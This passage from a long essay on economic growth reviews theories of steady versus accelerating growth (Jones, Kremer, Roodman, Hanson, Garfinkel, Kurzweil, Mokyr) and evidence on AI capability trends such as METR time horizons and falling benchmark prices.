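| Rising share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

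Over 80% of growth since 1950 came from changes that must eventually stop. Of the sources of that growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely. Time spent in school and the share of workers who do research both have upper limits. Output also rose as employers and universities lowered the barriers that had shut out women and Black Americans and wasted their talent, but there will be no further gains from this once the barriers are gone.

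Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of the entries are shaky. His 0.5 points for schooling is higher than either of the estimates Gordon cites. He "pencils in" the 0.3 points for better use of talent, and notes a study that found American factories had become less efficient at allocating resources. The split between research and population growth follows from his assumption that γ is one-third. Other economists have used past migrations, including European immigration to the United States, to estimate γ at between 0.7 and 1.3. These values imply long-run growth of 0.7% to 1.3% a year. Jones suspects the estimates are too high, because some of what one region gains from new arrivals may be another region's loss.

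### If the number of researchers stops rising

If the number of researchers stays fixed and the stock of ideas initially grows by 1% a year, growth slows because each discovery is harder to make than the last. With β at 3, growth falls to 0.5% a year after 33 years and 0.25% after a century, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

If the number of researchers instead falls by 1% a year from the same starting point, the stock of ideas never rises more than 59% above its present level, and living standards stop improving. Jones calls this the "empty planet" outcome, after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In high-income countries, women had about 1.7 children each in 2015–20, below the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

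Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States, its growth fell from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–18, and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, growth slowed only slightly, from 3.2% before 2003 to 3.0% after. But some Chinese research has aimed to catch up with existing technology, so it is unclear how much of it should count as a search for new ideas.

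The number of researchers could still grow even if the population doesn't. The world has fewer than 10 million of them, or one or two for every thousand people. Jones thinks that development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number by three or even seven, which would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add as much as another 0.3 points a year over the next century.

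Jones therefore does not forecast 2% growth for ever. He shares Gordon's view that gains from education are running out, and his theory allows for eventual growth well below the 1.2% a year that Gordon predicts for output per hour up to 2040. But Gordon thinks the slowdown began around 1970, while Jones thinks the temporary sources of growth could last another 50 or even 100 years.

### AI as the next invention needed to stay at 2%

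If ideas keep getting harder to find, an economy needs new breakthroughs just to maintain its growth rate. With only the steam engine, or only electricity, it would soon have run into diminishing returns. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, calls this the "Red Queen" theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. On this view, AI may be just the latest invention to keep growth from falling. In San Francisco, Jones suggested that it could prolong the 2% trend for another 50 years.

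Such an invention could be very valuable even though it wouldn't show up on a chart of growth rates. If growth would have fallen to 1% a year without AI but stays at 2% with it, people will be 64% richer after fifty years than they would otherwise have been.

The claim is hard to test because a flat growth rate could mean either that electricity and computers kept growth from falling or that they mattered less than people suppose. Jones acknowledges that nobody knows how the American economy would have grown without electricity. The findings on research productivity favour the first explanation, which is his, because they show independently of the 2% trend that something was pulling growth down.

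### A law or a coincidence?

In *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (Conversable Economist, 2023), the economist Timothy Taylor asks anyone forecasting a boom or a collapse to respect a trend that has lasted through 150 years of dramatic change. That is sensible advice for a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of growth, but Jones's own theory gives less reason to rely on the trend.

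Evidence from chips, crops and the wider economy counts against the older models, in which a constant research effort produces constant growth and a steady 2% would be close to a law. In the theory that replaced them, growth since 1950 is the sum of separate contributions from schooling, research, women's careers and population, which need not add up to 2%. If schooling had risen half as fast, growth would have been about 1.75%. Jones's breakdown starts around 1950, so it does not explain why growth was also close to 2% in the half-century before, when far fewer people worked in research.

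The steadiness therefore looks more like a coincidence than a law. Several great inventions still failed to produce a lasting acceleration in growth, which is a good reason to doubt that any particular new one will. But this history gives no reason to expect growth to return to 2% if the supply of research changes greatly. Past inventions gave researchers better instruments and took over some of their tasks, but the number of researchers still depended on the number of people.

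AI might remove that limit. In his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay the gains. In San Francisco he admitted that a career spent studying the 2% line had biased him towards expecting it to continue, yet he described that outcome as "the worst case scenario".

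A model that Jones built with Christopher Tonetti simulates both possibilities. In the version he presented in May 2026, growth rises from 2% to 3% a year over several decades if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If technology everywhere starts to improve as fast as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year before 2060.

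## The case for acceleration: ten thousand years of world output

Economists who think growth has accelerated measure the output of the whole world, starting with the first farmers instead of the 1870s. Over that span, the economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. At a constant growth rate, every doubling would take the same time. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years. The next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. Since then, a doubling has taken around 20 years.

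The growth rates below come from the gross world product (GWP) series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. David Roodman wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars.

| Period | World output at the end, $ billion | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.04 |
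| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9 |
| 1973–2000 | 36,806 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2019 | 73,600 | 3.7 |

These rates do not contradict the steady 2% in the United States, because they include population growth and, in recent decades, catch-up growth in poorer countries such as China, neither of which can raise world growth forever.

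### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas, more people

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known explanation of the acceleration. It combines two old assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows until technology can feed no more people. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many improvements, and each one benefits everybody.

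The model has four steps:

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and α (alpha) is below 1.
2. Population settles where income per person is at subsistence. Better technology therefore supports more people: growth of p = growth of A ÷ (1 − α).
3. Technology improves in proportion to the number of potential inventors: growth of A = g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
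4. Putting these together: growth of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α).

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The model's main prediction, step 4, is that the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself, so a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates reaching back a million years. Population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation. That figure overstates the fit, because nearly all the large values come from a few recent decades. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share fell to 62%. The earlier data also show some acceleration. Population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073% a year from then until 1600.

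His other test compares regions instead of using ancient growth rates. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and left their inhabitants with almost no contact until about 1500. The regions had all started with similar technology, so if more people means more ideas, the largest should have advanced furthest.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Density the model predicts |
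|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

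The comparison is ingenious, but it has only four or five data points. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model's estimate for the Americas is also too low by a factor of six. Even so, Tasmania is hard to explain if technology advances everywhere at a pace that doesn't depend on population.

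### How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

Kremer's prediction is a special case of a more general law:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is output or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential, meaning that its rate never changes. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic: the rate rises with Y, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The date follows from solving the equation:

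1. The yearly increase in Y is its growth rate times Y, so dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B).
2. Y^(−B) therefore falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. After t years it equals Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t, where Y₀ is the starting value.
3. Solving for Y gives Y = (Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B).
4. The bracket shrinks to zero, and Y becomes infinite, when t = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (s × B). Since s × Y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, this is the same as 1 ÷ (B × starting growth rate).

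Suppose B is 1 and output is now 100 and growing at 2% a year. Output would then reach infinity in 1 ÷ (1 × 0.02) = 50 years.

| Output | Growth rate, % a year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | 25 |
| 400 | 8 | 37.5 |
| 800 | 16 | 43.8 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 46.9 |
| 3,200 | 64 | 48.4 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Steady growth of 2% a year would bring output to about 270 in that time. A smaller positive B delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If B is 0.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, and output becomes infinite after 100 years.

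No real quantity can become infinite, so the law must fail before the date it gives. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Their curve required the population growth rate to keep rising, but it has fallen since the late 1960s.

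### Hanson's account: a series of eras

Hanson explains the same history as a succession of growth modes, or eras. The growth rate holds steady for a very long time and then jumps, rather than rising continuously. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | Largest source of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
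| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new era begins as a small, fast-growing activity inside the old economy. For a long time it hardly affects total output, but once it is large enough, the whole economy grows at its pace. Hanson thinks organised science may have been this activity for the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

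Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculates that if the next one repeats the pattern, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his later version, he puts the doubling time in days. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the change to come within a century or so, take less than five years, and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

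Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve he could find. Part of that advantage comes from having more adjustable parameters, which helps any curve fit. The forecast extrapolates from very few earlier jumps. Its picture of the present also looks doubtful so far, because an economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by 11% or 12% a year, while world output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson attributes the gap to a slow, unfinished transition from farming to industry.

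The failure of world growth to rise since 1973 counts against the theory that growth depends smoothly on size. If growth instead comes in eras, as in Hanson's account, a century and a half of steady growth on the frontier is to be expected in the middle of an era and is a poor guide to the next one. Hanson's account is therefore harder to refute, which is both a weakness and a strength.

### Roodman's model and the year 2047

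To get probabilities as well as a curve, Roodman added depreciation and a random shock at every instant to the growth law above, using mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices. A plague or an early invention then alters everything that follows, as in real history, so the model produces a range of possible histories. He fitted it to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 by finding the parameter values that make the recorded figures most probable.

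Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about a third less time than the one before. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. He then ran the model forward from 2019. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, shows the fitted line passing $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019.

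The model gives a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, but the calculation assumes that the real economy follows an equation of this form. The predicted date of the explosion is also less certain than its confidence range implies. With other choices of data it is 2041 or 2060, and when Roodman fitted the model to population instead of output, the median moved to 2175.

Recent growth gives two more reasons to doubt the date. First, without random shocks, output with a B of 0.55 would have to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later, since 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28) = 0.065. It was growing at little more than half that rate, which gives a date in the late 2060s by the same formula. Second, Roodman's median estimate for the explosion was 2031 when he used data only up to 2000, and adding the data through 2019 moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

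Roodman himself reports failures of his model. He refitted it at each date using only earlier data and checked how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than the model predicted, and output since 1990 was lower. Random shocks should not produce such runs of errors in the same direction. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long pattern implies.

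Roodman is interested in what the tendency to explode implies for growth theory, and he does not expect output to become infinite. In Robert Solow's standard model, growth settles at a constant rate because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman asks what happens if output is invested in both, as it is in machines. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it adds one unit of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation, which brings each input to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

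Models of this kind almost never settle into steady growth. They take off or decay, and small changes can determine which. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed to almost nothing. He therefore reads 2047 as a sign of instability in either direction, and writes that "realistic models of long-term development are unstable". Instability is a more defensible conclusion than the date, though it too depends on the assumption that output can produce every important input, including people. If another economic explosion comes, Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

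### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence behind these models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-time change from slow to fast growth explains the record at least as well.

His main complaint is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Newer archaeological estimates are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, though he does not trust them much either.

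Changing just one of these guesses can remove the acceleration from the data. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, which implies growth of 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.064% after it. If there were 252 million people in the year 1, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is quite possible. One of the data sets that Kremer used as a check has 300 million for that year, and Roodman adopted an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75%. When Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the early figures together, the median year moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test could miss the effect of an error in a single early figure.

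Without data from the Industrial Revolution, the statistical case for acceleration is weak. When Garfinkel fitted the growth law to population estimates that stop in 1700, B could have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to ordinary exponential growth.

Garfinkel also questions Kremer's theory. He thinks it exaggerates the role of invention in early growth and notes that it may not predict hyperbolic growth if one of its parameters is taken from recent data. That parameter is Jones's β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When β is included in Kremer's model, the growth rate of the population p is proportional to p raised to the power 1 − β × (1 − α). With α at two-thirds and β at 3, Jones's figure for the US economy, the exponent is zero and growth does not accelerate. Kremer notes, however, that including capital replaces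 1 − α with land's share of output, which might be only 0.1. The exponent would then be 0.7. Whether the theory predicts acceleration therefore depends on land's share, which nobody can measure for ancient farming.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Kremer's version, in which growth is strictly proportional to size, requires B to be 1, but any value above zero produces acceleration and an eventual explosion. Roodman also objected that comparing theories means little unless each one specifies what its errors should look like. Without that, any curve can be made to fit any data by attributing every miss to chance. For example, an S-shaped curve that levels off in 1950 would miss every later observation in the same direction, so a proper test would reject it.

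The point about testing is sound, but it is not enough to defend the hyperbolic law, because Roodman's own model has the same fault around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman granted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. His formal test also rejected only the idea that growth had been constant throughout history, which Garfinkel does not believe either.

Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration as an explanation, because it needs fewer assumptions and because growth has sped up in several stages since 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel replied that a change of growth regime that spread slowly from country to country would look just as gradual in world totals.

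On this evidence, the rise in growth since 1500 is well established, but the law that ties growth to the size of the economy is not. A forecast such as 2047 depends on that law. The rise alone supports the weaker claim that the growth rate has changed enormously before and so could change again.

### Why richer people having fewer children broke the pattern

Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once. In practice, population can grow only so fast, so as technology improved more quickly, population fell behind and income per person began to rise. At first, higher incomes kept more children alive and population grew faster still, but beyond a certain income, parents chose smaller families. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists: higher wages made parents' time more valuable, women's earnings rose relative to men's, and families spent more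 on educating each child.

The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–20. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's straight line implies that the world's population, which was 6.9 billion in 2010, should have been growing by 3.6% a year at that point, but the actual rate was 1.2%.

Kremer had expected this kind of slowdown. In the fuller version of his model, rising income eventually lowers population growth, and for plausible parameter values the economy ends up growing steadily, as in Jones's theory. The same mechanism can therefore produce ten thousand years of acceleration and then a modern period in which growth stops accelerating.

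Some of Roodman's illustrative values show how much the link to population matters. Suppose output rises by 1% and spending on every kind of investment rises with it. The extra capital and the extra skills eventually add 0.30% each to output. Extra research adds about 0.25%, if ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate Roodman derives from the American data of Bloom and colleagues. The total is about 0.85%, less than the initial 1%, so each round of growth is smaller than the last. The economy can keep growing only if something outside this feedback loop, such as a rising population, also raises output.

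Suppose that the number of workers also rises by 1% when output does, as it did in Malthus's world. Labour contributes another 0.30%, and the total becomes 1.15%. Each round is larger than the last, so growth accelerates. In this example, the demographic transition alone turns an accelerating economy into a steady one.

### Machines that work and multiply

Machines could restore the missing link between output and labour. Today a firm with more money can buy more equipment, but it cannot increase the world's supply of workers. If machines could do what workers and researchers do, extra output would buy extra labour, and the 0.30% would return to the loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates, but says they might not hold growth back if machine intelligence can replace human labour.

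The restored loop could also run faster than the old one. According to AI Impacts, the human population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. Factories can build machines far faster than parents can raise children, and software can be copied almost instantly. Machine owners also have no reason to want fewer machines as they get richer, as long as each one pays for itself.

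The argument depends only on the modern observation that ideas are non-rival and the assumption that machines can replace people, not on the disputed ancient data. But that assumption is demanding, because a few essential tasks that still require people could hold back the rest. The example also has a thin margin, equal to the return to research (0.25) minus the share of output that depends on land and other fixed resources (0.10). If ideas get harder to find much faster than Roodman assumes, or if energy and materials turn out to matter more, the total falls below 1% even with unlimited machine labour.

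Acceleration of this kind might be hard to see coming. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If that sector makes up 1% of output and grows by 50% a year, it adds only half a percentage point to overall growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. About six years later, it would make up 10% of output and add five points.

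## The case from capability: what technology can do has kept growing fast

Claims of stagnation, steady growth and acceleration are all about output. Other writers judge progress by what technology can do, and by that measure it has hardly slowed. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, extrapolates from past trends in computing and expects economic growth to accelerate. Mokyr argues from the history of science and makes the weaker claim that there is no technological reason for living standards to improve more slowly than before.

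### Computing per dollar

Computing has the longest record of fast improvement. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared modern machines with people doing sums by hand. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Over a century and a half, that averages 21% to 24% a year. He found that improvement sped up sharply around the Second World War, and it has been much faster than this average since then.

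Rough comparisons suggest that computing per dollar grew by about 50% a year in the post-war period. De Long calculated, half in jest, that a new iPhone built with the technology of 1957 would cost $150 trillion and use 30 times the world's electricity. If the real phone cost $1,000 in 2017, computing per dollar had grown by 54% a year. Kurzweil compares a smartphone with the IBM computer he used as a student, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought in 1963 for $30 million in 2023 dollars. The smartphone costs a few hundred dollars and is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful. If it costs $500 and is 300,000 times more powerful, computing per dollar grew by 48% a year.

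At 50% a year, computing per dollar doubles about every 20 months. That is very fast growth, but it is steady.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil argued that the growth rate of technological capability itself rises, because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, explains how he connects this to economic growth. Incomes grow mainly because labour productivity grows, and labour productivity grows mainly because technology improves. AI research is human work, so a machine that could do any human work could also improve its own design, and progress would speed up again.

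In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that policymakers considered 3.5% a year the fastest the American economy could safely grow, and that it could soon grow faster. FAI takes this to mean growth of at least 3.5% from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, when a housing bubble was starting, and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but about seven years after the essay, the United States entered its deepest recession since the 1930s. He left the key paragraph on growth out of later reprints.

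The economist Arnold Kling, who named these ideas "Kurzweilomics", said that output per person in 2025 would have to be more than five times its level some two decades earlier for the United States to outgrow the rising cost of pensions and health care. That would have required growth of about 8% a year, but output per person did not double.

Kurzweil's technical forecasts have held up much better than his economic ones. Computing kept getting cheaper rapidly, and he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "strong" artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any mental task, in 2033, so his date looks at worst a little early. Since he was broadly right about the technology and wrong about the economy, his mistake probably lies in how he inferred economic effects from technical progress.

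In 2024 Kurzweil called the slowdown in productivity "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade". He now explains it mainly by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products, many of which are free. As FAI points out, this weakens his forecast, because if GDP missed the benefits of the last wave of digital technology, it could miss those of the next.

Kurzweil's ideas still influence the AI industry. Elon Musk, who runs several technology companies, has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and triple-digit growth within about five years. To see what would count as evidence, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly US growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall far outside the model's 99% range for 2026 and 2027, but one at 5% would fall inside it and so would be little evidence that a new era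 had begun.

### Mokyr's argument from better instruments

In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2017) first explains why growth was so slow before 1750. People made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without knowing about microbes. Since they did not know why their methods worked, they improved them by luck and trial and error, which eventually ran into diminishing returns. From the eighteenth century, inventors increasingly drew on science.

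Scientists also learned from inventions. Sadi Carnot wrote his pioneering work on the theory of heat in 1824 after watching a steam engine. The Wright brothers flew 15 years before the physicist Ludwig Prandtl showed how to design wings by calculation.

Mokyr thinks technology helps science most by providing instruments that detect what human senses cannot. The scientific revolution of the seventeenth century depended on the telescope, the microscope and the barometer. In the twentieth century, X-ray crystallography, which shows how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other projects that won Nobel Prizes. Mokyr expects fast computers and lasers to have effects on the same scale. Lasers already help scientists analyse rocks in space, isolate single cells and detect gravitational waves. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from $95 million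 in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015, an average fall of 55% a year. In reply to those who say the easy discoveries have already been made, Mokyr argues that science creates better tools for making harder ones.

AI has since provided one of the best examples of a new instrument. Determining a protein's shape by crystallography can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that crystallographers had collected over decades, so an older instrument made the new one possible. AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape, but turning that knowledge into a safe drug still takes years of laboratory work and trials.

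This view of science is one reason Mokyr gives little weight to TFP. If a laser helps a chemist discover a new material, the economic gain may come decades later in a different industry. TFP also ignores costs that producers don't pay. Suppose a power company replaces a fossil-fuel plant that makes electricity for 15 cents a kilowatt-hour with a wind farm that makes it for 15.5 cents. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm does not warm the climate. For the same reason, TFP growth was overstated in the age of coal and leaded petrol, so the later slowdown may be smaller than it appears.

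These are good reasons to distrust TFP, but the most serious evidence against Mokyr does not depend on it. Bloom and colleagues found that in research on crops, chips and diseases, new ideas became harder to find even though researchers were using ever better computers and instruments. Mokyr does not estimate whether tools will improve fast enough to offset this difficulty in future, and he accepts that the question of diminishing returns is unresolved. His history gives good reason to expect more powerful tools, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how much growth those tools will bring.

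### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts.

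*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that a year later the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024, so capability measured this way has accelerated.

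How much work a model with a one-week horizon saves depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person five days and each attempt by the model has an independent 50% chance of success. On average, the model needs two attempts to get a correct result, and someone has to check both. The task then takes two days of human time if each check takes one day, but six days if each check takes three, which is longer than doing it without the model.

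The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look faster than it was, because models were then moving through the easier range. It does not explain the growth from five hours to a week, because difficulty rises fairly regularly with length for tasks longer than half an hour.

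A bigger gap in the measure is the kind of work it covers. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, such as much of coding and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

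### The falling price of a benchmark score

The price of AI has fallen about as fast as its time horizon has grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks are standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In early 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

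How fast the cost falls depends on the task and on how long ago AI first reached the score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. If so, part of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

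Other researchers have found slower declines. They mostly study the price per token, the fragment of text by which AI companies charge.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall in price, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92 |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given benchmark performance | 80–90 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) | List price per token at constant capability and speed | about 70 |
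| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | List price per token at constant capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | about 40 |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest option at any given time, so their estimate applies to a buyer who always switches to it. Zhu averages over the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. The price per question also falls when a model needs fewer tokens to answer, which the price per token doesn't reflect.

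Two of Zhu's results are still reasons for caution. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when important new models appeared, and there was no further fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, though the data were too thin to test the 13-fold figure. Researchers know least about this price, which matters most to a business that wants finished work.

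### What the units mean

Benchmark scores can rank AI models, but they are a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heating, but each extra point on a test may not be the same amount of capability. One point might take a model from useless to useful, and the next might make no practical difference. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, compared with 6 points a year among other models. But nobody knows how much more economic value 14 points bring than 6.

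In Zhu's work on prices, six benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into the models' training data. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the estimated price decline under two of the three statistical methods Zhu tried.

Roodman and Bye compare the fall in AI prices to the price of a $50,000 car dropping to $296 in two years. The comparison conveys the speed of the fall well but exaggerates its value. A car is worth about as much to its driver whatever else is on sale, but AI that achieves a given score on a science exam is worth less once better models are available. Few people would buy more of it just because it had become 13 times cheaper.

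### Fast series and large effects

Capability charts are also biased because writers choose technologies that have improved quickly. They seldom plot house building, for example. Even famous technologies improve at very different rates. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI fell faster than the prices of other technologies: four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. If these ratios compare continuous rates of decline, they imply the yearly improvements below. The result for computing agrees with calculations from De Long and Kurzweil, which suggests that this reading is right.

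| Technology | Improvement per dollar, % a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity (century to 1973) | 5 |
| Lithium batteries | 15 |
| Computing | 53 |
| DNA sequencing | 90 |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 1,200 |

Electricity improved the most slowly of the five technologies, but it has probably raised output the most so far. Gordon places it among the inventions behind the fast productivity growth of 1920 to 1970. DNA sequencing became cheaper much faster than electricity but has had no visible effect on national productivity. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that the fastest-improving technologies bring the most growth. How widely people can use a technology seems to matter more than how quickly it improves.

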